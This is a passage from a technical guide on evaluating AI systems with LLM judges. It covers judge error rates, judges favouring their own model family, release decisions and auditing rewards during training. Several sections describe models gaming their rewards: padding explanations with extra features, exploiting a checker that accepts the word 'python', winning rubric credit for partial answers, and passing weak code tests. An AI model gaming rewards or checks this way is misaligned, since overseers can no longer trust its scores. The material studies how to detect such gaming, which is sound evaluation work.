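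This takes no new labels, but the evaluator needs a source for the bounds. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), which studies bounds of this kind, takes them from external calibration. The evaluator can't get them from a panel of judges alone unless the judges' errors are independent or the evaluator knows how they are related.

The same reasoning works when the calibration sample lacks one kind of answer. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, 20% of an agent's runs were of a kind with no usable labels, and successful runs of other kinds made up 44.5% of the total. The agent's success rate would be 44.5% if every run in that 20% failed and 64.5% if every one succeeded. The true rate, 52.5%, is within this range. Applying the error rates from short runs to all runs gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the range.

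*Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds on the judge's error rates to get a single estimate instead of a range. Within those bounds, the method looks for the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. It still needs some labels, and in the latest version the bounds come from those same labels.

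On toxic comments and on potentially unsafe replies, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best existing methods, roughly the same reduction as 10% more labels would give. A version that estimates error rates separately for different groups of answers reduced the error by more than 30% in some tests with few labels.

If the bounds are wrong, the estimate is biased, and collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. Shen and colleagues' analysis implies that when most answers are good, a mistake about the judge's sensitivity does the most harm, because it affects the most answers.

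Wrong bounds are especially risky for a pass-or-fail decision. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses bounds to make a statistical test of a model's quality more powerful, but warns that the test may pass unfit models too often if the judge is worse than the bounds allow. The company should use the ends of the confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity as its bounds, and widen them if the labels came from another system.

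## Check comparisons between systems and decisions to release

After the correction for the judge's known error, B won 68.2 to 64.9. But if the judge's specificity on B's answers is 0.60 instead of 0.80, B's true rate is 60% and A wins 64.9 to 63.6.

A smaller difference in specificity would also reverse the order. B needs a true rate of about 63% to match A's total, and its rate falls below that once specificity on its answers drops below about 0.64. Higher sensitivity on B's answers could also reverse the order, because fewer good answers would then account for the same approvals, but with specificity at 0.80, sensitivity would have to reach 0.99.

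A calibration sample that mixes the two systems would hide the problem. If specificity is 0.80 on A and 0.60 on B, the judge is right on about 82% of all answers, and its overall specificity is about 0.70. Applying that 0.70 to both systems gives corrected scores of 62.0 for A and 66.3 for B, which would widen B's false lead from 1.6 points to 4.3. The company therefore has to measure the judge's error separately for each system.

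Fiedler found this failure with real judges. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge had approved 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind. With labels for each model's own answers, the tuned form of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) excluded the true lead of 4.8 points.

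On law questions, the same judge overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points. But it estimated the gap between them at 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6, because the two errors happened to cancel. A judge's average accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of whether it will rank two models correctly.

### Small gains are easy to reverse

When a company compares two versions of a system, the true difference is often small, so slightly uneven judging can make the worse one look better. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) works through a case where the new version's share of good answers is 2 percentage points higher. The judge's specificity is 0.95 on both versions, but its sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new one, perhaps because the new version writes in a different style.

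| | Good answers | Sensitivity | Good answers approved | Bad answers approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 63% | 0.90 | 56.70% | 1.85% | 58.55% |
| New version | 65% | 0.87 | 56.55% | 1.75% | 58.30% |

The true gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25. If the company knew only that neither error rate differed by more than three points between versions, the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

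Ruling out such a small difference takes a lot of labels. The company would need about 870 good answers from each version to measure the gap in sensitivity with a margin of error of 3 points.

### Judges favor their own model family

One common cause of uneven error is that judges tend to favor answers from their own model or its *family*, the models a developer releases under one name, such as Claude or Qwen. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one.

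Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. This way, a model that writes well doesn't look biased just for ranking itself highly. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did, which is about the same as the 1.25-place gap between the second-ranked and sixth-ranked models.

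All eight judges favored their own answers, by 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B up to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 200 questions, hiding the authors' names did not reduce the average preference, which was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether a judge or the other judges ranked an answer more accurately.

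How often a judge prefers its own answers is a poor measure of its bias toward them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked Opus first. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competing ones, but that was higher than the other judges ranked them.

Measures of how much judges prefer their own model family can mix bias with quality in the same way. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of downloadable models compare pairs of answers, with no judge grading its own output. Qwen judges supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than those of other families, while Yi judges showed no preference for Yi's. These results arose largely because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

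When Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, the Qwen and Yi judges looked equally biased. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judges and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judges and 42.1% from the others. Across the four families, answers received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from judges in their own family than from other judges.

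Familiarity may explain part of the preference. A language model can calculate the probability of a text, and by this measure, text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable per word piece. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the family effect in their statistical model shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could make text both more predictable and more highly rated.

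A judge can favor its own output even on criteria that a program can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether code passed particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from an unrelated model. Part of the reason may be that GPT-5's own failures are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how hard it was to judge, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and GPT-5 showed no preference for its own code in the easiest group.

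Some judges do not favor their own answers. On HealthBench, the Llama judges did not, but GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points higher than a majority vote of five judges did, after an adjustment for GPT-5's general strictness. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but no family preference in Llama or Mistral models.

If A runs on a Claude model and B on a GPT model, the company should use a judge from neither family. A panel of judges from several families also helps, though in Pombal and colleagues' tests it reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. A judge from an unrelated family can still judge two models unevenly, as Mistral Large did with Gemma and Qwen. And a judge doesn't always favor a model from its own family. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 31B also wrongly put Gemma 3 behind, by 11.5 points.

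### Label the same questions for both systems

The company can find out directly how far uneven judging distorts B's lead. A judge overstates a system's share of good answers by

bias = (1 − specificity) × share bad − (1 − sensitivity) × share good,

and it overstates B's lead by B's bias minus A's. With a specificity of 0.80 on A and 0.60 on B, the judge overstates A's share by 2.9 points and B's by 10. B's true lead on the open-ended answers is therefore 2.9 points instead of 10.

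*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) measured this kind of distortion in a study of how models respond to pressure. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, then received follow-up messages that either asked them to reconsider or insisted that the subject was real. An automatic scorer marked whether each reply made an unsupported claim, using rules for clear cases and a judge for ambiguous ones.

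The scorer's overall F1 score was high, at 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 replies. But the share of acceptable replies it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%, depending on the message. With only 48 replies per message, chance could explain these differences.

Crayton then labeled 300 matched cases, in which the same model answered the same question under each message. In the scorer's results, a message that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. With the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to 7.8), so the scorer had overstated the effect by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons kept their direction with the reference labels.

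Correcting the scores with error rates from the smaller sample was much less informative. For one comparison that kept its direction, the corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Crayton compared messages rather than systems, but the same arithmetic applies to two systems. The reference labels came from two language models, so the study measured how far automated graders diverged but can't establish which was right.

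The company should therefore have people label A's and B's answers to the same randomly chosen questions. It can then calculate B's lead separately from the labels and from the judge's verdicts on those answers, and report the difference between the two leads with its interval. It should decide beforehand how large a difference it would tolerate. It can also label difficult cases to look for faults, but it should keep them out of this calculation. On a set that Crayton had filled with difficult cases, the scorer's F1 was only 0.669.

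### A better score may not mean a better outcome

Even if the labels confirm that B gives better answers, the company still doesn't know whether B will solve more of its customers' problems. Of the three kinds of evidence that can support an evaluation, only one addresses that question directly.

| Evidence | What the evaluator compares | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on outputs | The judge's and people's verdicts on the same answers | Whether better answers improve the outcome |
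| Agreement on rankings | The order of several systems by score and by people's preference | Whether a small change to one system will help |
| Prediction across past changes | Each change's effect on the score and on the outcome in live use | Whether the next change is like the past ones |

A judge can agree with human raters about every answer and still fail to predict whether a new version will help customers, because the raters may reward something customers don't need. If the judge and the raters both prefer thorough explanations, a version that explains more will score higher, even though customers might give up before they reach the instructions.

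Agreement on rankings often comes from large differences between systems. Schultzberg constructs an example with two kinds of change, one that scores badly on both the evaluation and the outcome and one that scores well on both. Within each kind, the evaluation score has no relationship to the outcome. Across both kinds combined, the squared correlation is 0.81, where 1 would be perfect prediction. A benchmark that correctly ranks a weak model below a strong one could likewise fail to predict the effect of editing a prompt.

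A correct ranking also doesn't establish the size of a difference. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a person compared code recovered from compiled programs with versions that a language model had cleaned up. They ranked the methods similarly, but the judge reported an improvement 2.8 times as large as the person's. With one rater and 20 pairs, we can't tell whose estimate was more accurate.

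A company can get direct evidence from a live test (or A/B test), which gives a new version to a random share of users and compares their outcomes with everyone else's. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports that five agents developed with the help of judges all raised customer satisfaction in live use. This is encouraging, but a company needs a record that also includes small gains and failures to learn how large a gain in score must be before it can safely skip the live test.

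### Use past changes to set a rule

Schultzberg's method starts with a log of past changes of one kind, such as revisions to a support agent's prompt. The log records each change's effect on the evaluation and in a live test, with the uncertainty of both. The main example has 200 changes, and the outcome is the share of customers whose problem the agent solves without passing them to a person or hearing from them again within a week.

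Noise in both measurements makes the relationship look weaker than it is:

observed squared correlation = true squared correlation × *r*<sub>evaluation</sub> × *r*<sub>live</sub>.

Each *r* is the share of the variation in measured effects that comes from real differences between changes. If *r* is 0.8 for the evaluation and 0.5 for the live tests, a true squared correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.24. A team that sees this lower figure could wrongly discard a useful evaluation.

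The remedy is to subtract the known noise from the variation in each measurement before calculating the correlation. In simulations with 200 changes, a true correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the estimate averaged about 0.13 without this correction and 0.53 with it. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

The team then uses the corrected relationship to predict the live effect of a new change from its measured gain on the evaluation. In Schultzberg's example,

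predicted live effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (measured gain − 0.5),

with all quantities in percentage points. The true effect varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22. For a measured gain of 2.94 points, the prediction is 0.28, which leaves a 10% chance that the change does no good or does harm.

If the team accepts a 10% risk, it ships any change that gains at least 2.94 points, rejects any that loses at least 3.02, and runs a live test on everything in between. Under this rule, the team ships 14% of changes, rejects 6% and tests the other 80%. About 5% of the shipped changes would fail to help, rather than 10%, because most gain more than the minimum. The rule limits how often a shipped change fails, but not how much damage a bad one can do.

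A noisier evaluation needs a higher threshold. Doubling its standard error from 1 point to 2 raises the shipping threshold to 5.18 points. A short log also makes the rule less reliable. When Schultzberg simulated logs with a 5% risk limit, 20% of the logs with 100 changes produced a rule that exceeded the limit, compared with 6% of those with 400 changes.

### What can break the rule

The rule assumes that the next change comes from the same population as those in the log and that true effects follow a bell curve. It also assumes that the team knows how noisy its measurements are and that errors in the evaluation are unrelated to errors in the live test. Schultzberg simulated several violations of these assumptions with a 10% risk limit.

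| Departure | True squared correlation | Average estimate | Shipped changes that fail to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5.2% |
| Reported standard errors are 20% too small | 0.60 | 0.34 | 2.2% |
| Errors in the two measurements correlate at 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 11.6% |
| One change in five follows a weaker relationship | 0.33 | 0.34 | 26.2% |

Understating the noise makes the rule too cautious, while correlated errors make it too permissive. Errors can be correlated when a judge scores the same conversations that the live test measures. The last departure is the hardest to notice because the estimated correlation is nearly right overall. It doesn't hold for unusual changes, though, and some of those score high enough to ship.

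A team can avoid part of this problem by fitting a separate rule to each known kind of change. In another simulation, the squared correlation was 0.72 for changes that resembled prompt edits and 0.02 for changes that resembled model replacements. A single rule fitted to both groups, with a 5% risk limit, shipped some of the model replacements, and 10.6% of the replacements it shipped failed to help. A rule fitted only to model replacements sent all of them to a live test.

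The log can be misleading if the team ran live tests only on changes that had already done well on the evaluation. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the method then gives a perfect correlation when the true squared correlation is 0.6. Uneven judging can also distort the rule, for instance if the judge favors a replacement model's style. Subtracting random noise doesn't correct that bias, so the team still needs labels from the old and new versions.

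### Audit shipped changes at random

Once a team ships changes without live tests, it stops learning whether those changes help. Developers may then find ways to raise the score without helping users, while the changes that still go to live tests look normal.

Schultzberg's remedy is to randomly pick some of the changes that qualify for shipping and run live tests on them too. These audits need not delay a release, because the team can ship the change to most users and keep a small group on the old version for comparison.

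To test this, Schultzberg simulated a product for which, from the seventh period on, true evaluation gains beyond 2 points reduced the benefit to users. Without audits, 31% of shipped changes failed to help, though the promised limit was 10%. Monitoring only the changes that the rule sent to live tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. Auditing 40% of the changes that qualified for shipping detected it in 96% of runs, typically within three or four periods. The best audit rate depends on how many changes a team ships and how much harm a bad one could do.

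### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg also applied the method to real data from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article on random groups of readers. The analysis covers 183 headline changes. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

The corrected squared correlation was only 0.023. Noise can't explain such a weak relationship, because it would have reduced the uncorrected value by only about a third. At a 10% risk limit, a headline had to gain 134 points to ship without a live test, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so the rule sent all 183 changes to a live test.

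This result makes sense for a poorly matched evaluation. A headline can attract clicks by withholding the information that the judge rewarded. A judge that rated how tempting a headline was might have predicted clicks better. The 183 changes also include ten kinds of edit, with 9 to 27 examples of each, which is too few to rule out a useful relationship for any one kind.

The analysis shows that the rule can decline to ship when the evidence is weak. Schultzberg set aside half of the click data to check the rule's decisions, but nothing shipped, so that half went unused. The evidence that the rule ships the right changes therefore comes only from mathematics and simulation.

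The company choosing between A and B has no log of similar replacements, so it can't set a threshold for skipping the live test. It should randomly assign half of its customers to A and the other half to B, then compare how many problems each assistant solves.

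## Audit a reward before and during training

Suppose the company picks B and wants to improve it. The company already has a judge that approves or rejects B's answers, so it could use those approvals as a *reward*, the score that training is meant to increase. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

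A judge that is accurate enough to evaluate B may not be accurate enough to train it, because training makes whatever the judge wrongly approves more common. In the company's calibration sample, 70% of B's answers were good and the judge approved 69%. Suppose one answer in a hundred only restates the customer's problem in sympathetic words, and the judge approves all such answers. They add just one percentage point to the approval rate in an evaluation, but each receives the full reward, so training will tend to produce more of them. If they grew to half of B's answers and the mix of other answers stayed the same, the approval rate would rise to 84% while the share of good answers fell to 35%. The judge's specificity would drop from 80% to 19% even though the judge itself had not changed, because most bad answers would now be the kind it wrongly approves.

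*Checking the Checkers* cites a real checker whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it graded got stronger. An error rate measured before training may therefore be badly out of date by the end.

### How far a proxy can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a proxy score diverges from the true score as a language model is optimized against the proxy. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the gold model, as a stand-in for the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the same answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

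One way to optimize is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that

gold score = *d* × (*α* − *βd*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and beyond *d* = *α*/*β* the answers are worse than with no selection at all. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve with the same rise and fall. Since the gold model is itself only a model, the experiment shows how a proxy departs from a known target, not how it departs from human judgment.

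More labels let a proxy withstand more optimization, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of labeled comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* passes roughly log *M*, moving further from the original model adds risk without raising the limit on the gain. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises that limit by only 41%. The formula closely fit experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It omits constants that depend on the task, so a developer can't use it to calculate when to stop.

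### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

How much harm an error does in training depends on whether the model can learn to cause it. *Checking the Checkers* reviews 58 studies of this. Random errors shrink the learning signal to (sensitivity + specificity − 1) times its original size, so the model usually learns more slowly but in the right direction. In one experiment, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of mathematics questions, and a model's accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

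An error with a reliable trigger can be far worse. In an experiment on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted responses that contained the word "python". After training, the model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The company therefore needs to know which bad answers its judge approves, as well as how many.

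### Before training, compare pairs of outputs

Training depends on which outputs score higher than others, so the first thing to measure is how often the reward gives the higher score to the worse of two outputs. This rate is the *selection error*, with a tie counting as half an error. The second thing to measure is whether the reward scores outputs above their true quality on average.

Both measurements need a standard of truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where a program can compute the truth exactly. In this task, rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. A model must explain a decision by citing the features behind it. Its true score combines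 precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a minimal set that the model cites).

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained models on deliberately flawed versions of this score, while also scoring every attempt with the exact version. The starting model had a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from two training runs.

| Reward | Selection error before training | True score after training |
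|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Ignores padding | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Treats some related features as one | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The reward that ignored padding checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Adding features can't make a list less sufficient, so citing nearly everything reliably earns full marks. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. Even with perfect recall, that gives a precision of 3/8 and a true score of about 0.55. In the first run, the reward finished at 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The recall reward had the same weakness and finished at 0.974, with a true score of 0.692.

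The noisy reward in the fifth row did about as much damage, but its own score was also low by the end of training (0.515 and 0.346), so nobody would have mistaken the result for a success. The reward that checked only the decision had the worst selection error but didn't do the most damage. Nearly every attempt stated the right decision and got the same score, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

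After accounting for such wasted steps, Arunkumar and colleagues found that selection error reduced true quality 2.3 times as much when a reward was biased upward as when it was biased downward. They explain this by saying that a model can exploit an overgenerous reward, while a harsh one mostly wastes good work.

They also tried a language model as a judge. At the start of training, it scored explanations at 0.884 when their true score was 0.731, and they expected the model being trained to exploit this gap. But on examples from the training tasks, the judge's selection error was only 0.090, and it leaned slightly downward. The trained model reached 0.865, about the same as when trained with the exact reward. This was a single run, but it shows why an evaluator should check rankings as well as average scores.

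The audit is better at predicting which rewards will do harm than how much harm they will do. In ten further runs with other software, models or settings, the reward that ignored padding always did worse than the exact one, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations that Arunkumar and colleagues tested accounted for the smaller gaps. The models had only about 4 billion parameters, and few tasks allow such an exact standard of truth.

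For a judge that only approves or rejects, the company can calculate the selection error from figures it already has:

selection error = 1 − (sensitivity + specificity)/2.

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, this is 0.15. Of all B's answers, the judge wrongly approves 6% and wrongly rejects 7%, so its average lean on them is close to zero. But that average would hide a tendency to approve sympathetic restatements. The company should write answers that are easy to produce and useless to customers, then see whether the judge approves them, as with the constructed cases for testing checkers.

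### Change one thing and see whether the reward falls

In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used this approach on a reward for AI agents that search for documents and cite them. In records of real searches, they replaced a citation with one to a genuine document that the agent had never retrieved. The answer and the searches stayed the same, so a sound reward should fall. On 593 questions, the original reward failed to fall 4.3% of the time when a simple word-matching program chose the replacement, and 6.7% of the time when they chose the most successful of up to eight replacements.

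One stronger penalty for citing unretrieved documents eliminated these failures across 593 questions, though the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%. A larger set of penalties did worse, failing 3.4% of the time with the most successful replacements. In one case, the replacement gained 0.81 points under the original reward and lost 1.2 to the new penalty. But it also removed a 0.8-point penalty for citing a document outside the benchmark's answer key, so it still came out 0.41 points ahead. An evaluator therefore has to retest the whole reward after adding a check.

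A reward can pass this test without changing the behavior it was meant to prevent. Liu and colleagues trained one model with the original reward and one with the stronger penalty. The penalty applied to only 18 of 58,368 training attempts because the agent already seldom cited unretrieved documents. The training method compares attempts within a group, so the penalty also had no effect in groups where every attempt received it. The second model's citations were about 2 points more accurate, but each reward had only one run, so chance differences in training could explain the gap. The runs did not show that citing unretrieved documents became rarer.

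### During training, score the same outputs twice

Once training starts, the evaluator should regularly save some outputs and score them with both the reward and an independent check. If both scores rise, the model is probably improving, but if only the reward rises, the model may be exploiting errors in the reward.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of the reward used to train a model to answer medical and science questions. A small judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward by marking answers against rubrics. Every 25 steps, three stronger judges from different companies marked answers to the same 300 questions in each subject. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to credit, the share that all three stronger judges rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to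 75% on science questions.

Focusing on new credits shows what the model is currently learning from training. An average over all criteria would include many that the model already met before training, which could hide the change. Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion makes the count conservative, although they could all make the same mistake.

GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or when it was just on the right topic. When a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, provided the reward, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. HealthBench, which was not part of the reward, showed a similar difference. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it was still rising at the end of training. GPT-4o-mini's scores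 kept rising until about the end of training, so they gave no sign of when to stop.

A stronger judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Even with GPT-OSS-120B supplying the reward, strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. An independent check that uses the same rubric as the reward will miss such faults.

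The evaluator should also track simple properties of the outputs. In the study of access rules, models that learned to pad cited more features, with the count rising from 5.1 to 8.6 in one run, while their explanations got shorter. Tracking length alone would have missed the padding.

### After training, inspect what earned the reward

Some outputs earn rewards they shouldn't, and an evaluator has to read a sample to find out why. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) reports a preregistered study of this problem in code. Zhang trained a small model on 250 programming tasks from MBPP, a public benchmark, five times with each of two rewards. One reward used the benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 tests per task.

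With the original tests as the reward, 8.82% of rewarded attempts were false passes, which passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Zhang checked all 2,821 false passes against written rules, with a person deciding how to treat the faults found in each task. The code was actually wrong in 1,342 of them (47.57%). The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many false passes came from the same few tasks.

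The rest had four other causes:

- The additional tests rejected correct code.
- The tests used inputs that the task did not allow.
- The program followed a different but acceptable convention.
- The program ran into a time or resource limit.

If code fails a stricter test because the code is wrong, the reward needs tests that catch the error. But if the test is wrong, adding it to the reward would teach the model to avoid a correct solution. Treating every failure on the larger set as wrong code would have roughly doubled Zhang's count. The estimated share of wrong code fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as the audit documented more faults in the tests. This part of the study was exploratory, but two other small models gave similarly large shares, 45.37% and 62.78%.

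The false passes inflated the reward without measurably harming the model. The model trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the one trained on the larger test set. On tasks kept out of training, it did 0.20 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points worse to 0.42 points better. The share of false passes did not grow during training, and untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. One likely reason is that each task had its own wrong solutions, so the model had no general trick to learn, unlike in the padding case. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the main runs lasted 400 steps, so larger models or longer training could give different results.

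Zhang could also predict where false passes would appear. Before training, the model wrote 16 solutions to each task, and Zhang ran both sets of tests on them. On tasks where this revealed a false pass, 45.9% of rewarded attempts during training were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Fixing the tests for 18 tasks would remove about half of the false passes. The company could similarly find the questions its judge is likely to get wrong by having people label several of B's answers to each question before training.

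Reading outputs by hand is slow, so researchers are also trying to automate it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a system that looks for exploitation in training outputs. It also introduces a test environment that gives the judge known biases, so evaluators can check whether an inspection method finds them.

### What a reward model's benchmark score predicts

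A developer who uses a trained reward model instead of a judge can look up the reward model's accuracy on a public benchmark. That accuracy predicts how well the reward model picks the best of several finished answers, but it poorly predicts what happens in training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it works for selecting answers and for reinforcement learning. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must identify the one correct answer among four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 answers. When 17 reward models were used for reinforcement learning, very low scores went with worse results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest scorers did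 much worse because they came from a different base model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for good training results.

Other studies found an even weaker link between benchmark scores and results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models in training. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained over 60%.

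Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can have opposite effects. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily with both, but the language model trained with Qwen3-14B improved and the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Both reward models explain their choices, and the explanations suggest a reason. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59.0% of its correct choices, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply, but only because the reply uses bullet points. Training on that preference could increase the use of bullet points without making replies more sympathetic.

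Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used in training, accuracy correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with the training results. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a choice counted as correct only if its reason was also sound. But the comparison covers only a handful of reward models, and a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other reasons matched them. A written reason may also not be what determined the choice.

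A developer can use benchmark accuracy to rule out poor reward models. To choose among the rest, the developer should run a short training trial with each and compare the results on an independent check.

### Measure improvement with something other than the reward

Showing that training improved a model requires a measure other than the reward. If the company trains B on its judge's approvals and the approval rate rises from 70% to 85%, the company knows that training raised approvals but not whether B's answers are better.

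The other measure also has to be able to detect what the reward misses. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding model on real access policies, using an overall score that combined precision and recall. The model cited nearly every feature and got the highest score, 0.779, even though its precision tied for the lowest. Someone who relied on that score would have picked the model that padded.

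The company should therefore collect blind labels for B's answers from before and after training, on questions not used in training, and then run a live test. If it later adds those labels to the reward, it will need a new measure to support its next claim of improvement.

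## Report a verdict that the proxy decided

Someone who did not run the evaluation usually has to act on its result. If the company's evaluator reports only that B scores higher, that person can't tell that B's win depends on a judge, or how often the judge is wrong.

### What the report has to contain

The report should give the verified and judged results separately, along with the combination rule and its weights. It should also state the break-even point and the result without the judge, because few readers will calculate them, even though they could do so from this information.

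The report should also include the judge's name and version, the prompt, and the rubric. Yorke's total changed by 4 points when the same judge gave its verdicts without reasoning, so "graded by a language model" is too vague for anyone to repeat the grading. If the judge returned no verdict on some answers, the report should include the number of those answers and how the evaluator counted them.

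The judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system come next, with the number of good and bad answers used to calculate each figure. The corrected result comes last, with its interval.

### Three labels for a verdict

A reader in a hurry needs a label that shows how far to trust the verdict. To choose the label, the evaluator checks whether the verdict changes without the judged results, then whether the verdict stays the same across the whole corrected interval.

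| Label | Verdict without the judge | Verdict across the corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| Settled by verified checks | The same | The same throughout |
| Decided by the proxy, with support | Different | The same throughout |
| Undetermined | Either | Changes somewhere in the interval |

A verdict is "decided by the proxy, with support" when it depends on the judge's scores but the judge's measured error can't overturn it. If that error could overturn it, the verdict is proxy-decided in the sense defined in the first section, and the right label is "undetermined".

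If nobody has measured the judge's error, the interval must include every score the judge could have given. Under the company's weights, A would then need to lead by more than 66.7 points on the tests for the verdict to be labeled "settled by verified checks". Under an all-must-pass r, the evaluator can call any output that fails its tests settled without measuring the judge's error.

All of this assumes that the company has already audited its tests.

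### A specimen report for A and B

The misleading version fits on one line: "B scores higher, 67.6 to 66.0." The table below shows what the company could report instead.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests (verified, 60% of the total) | A 70%, B 66% |
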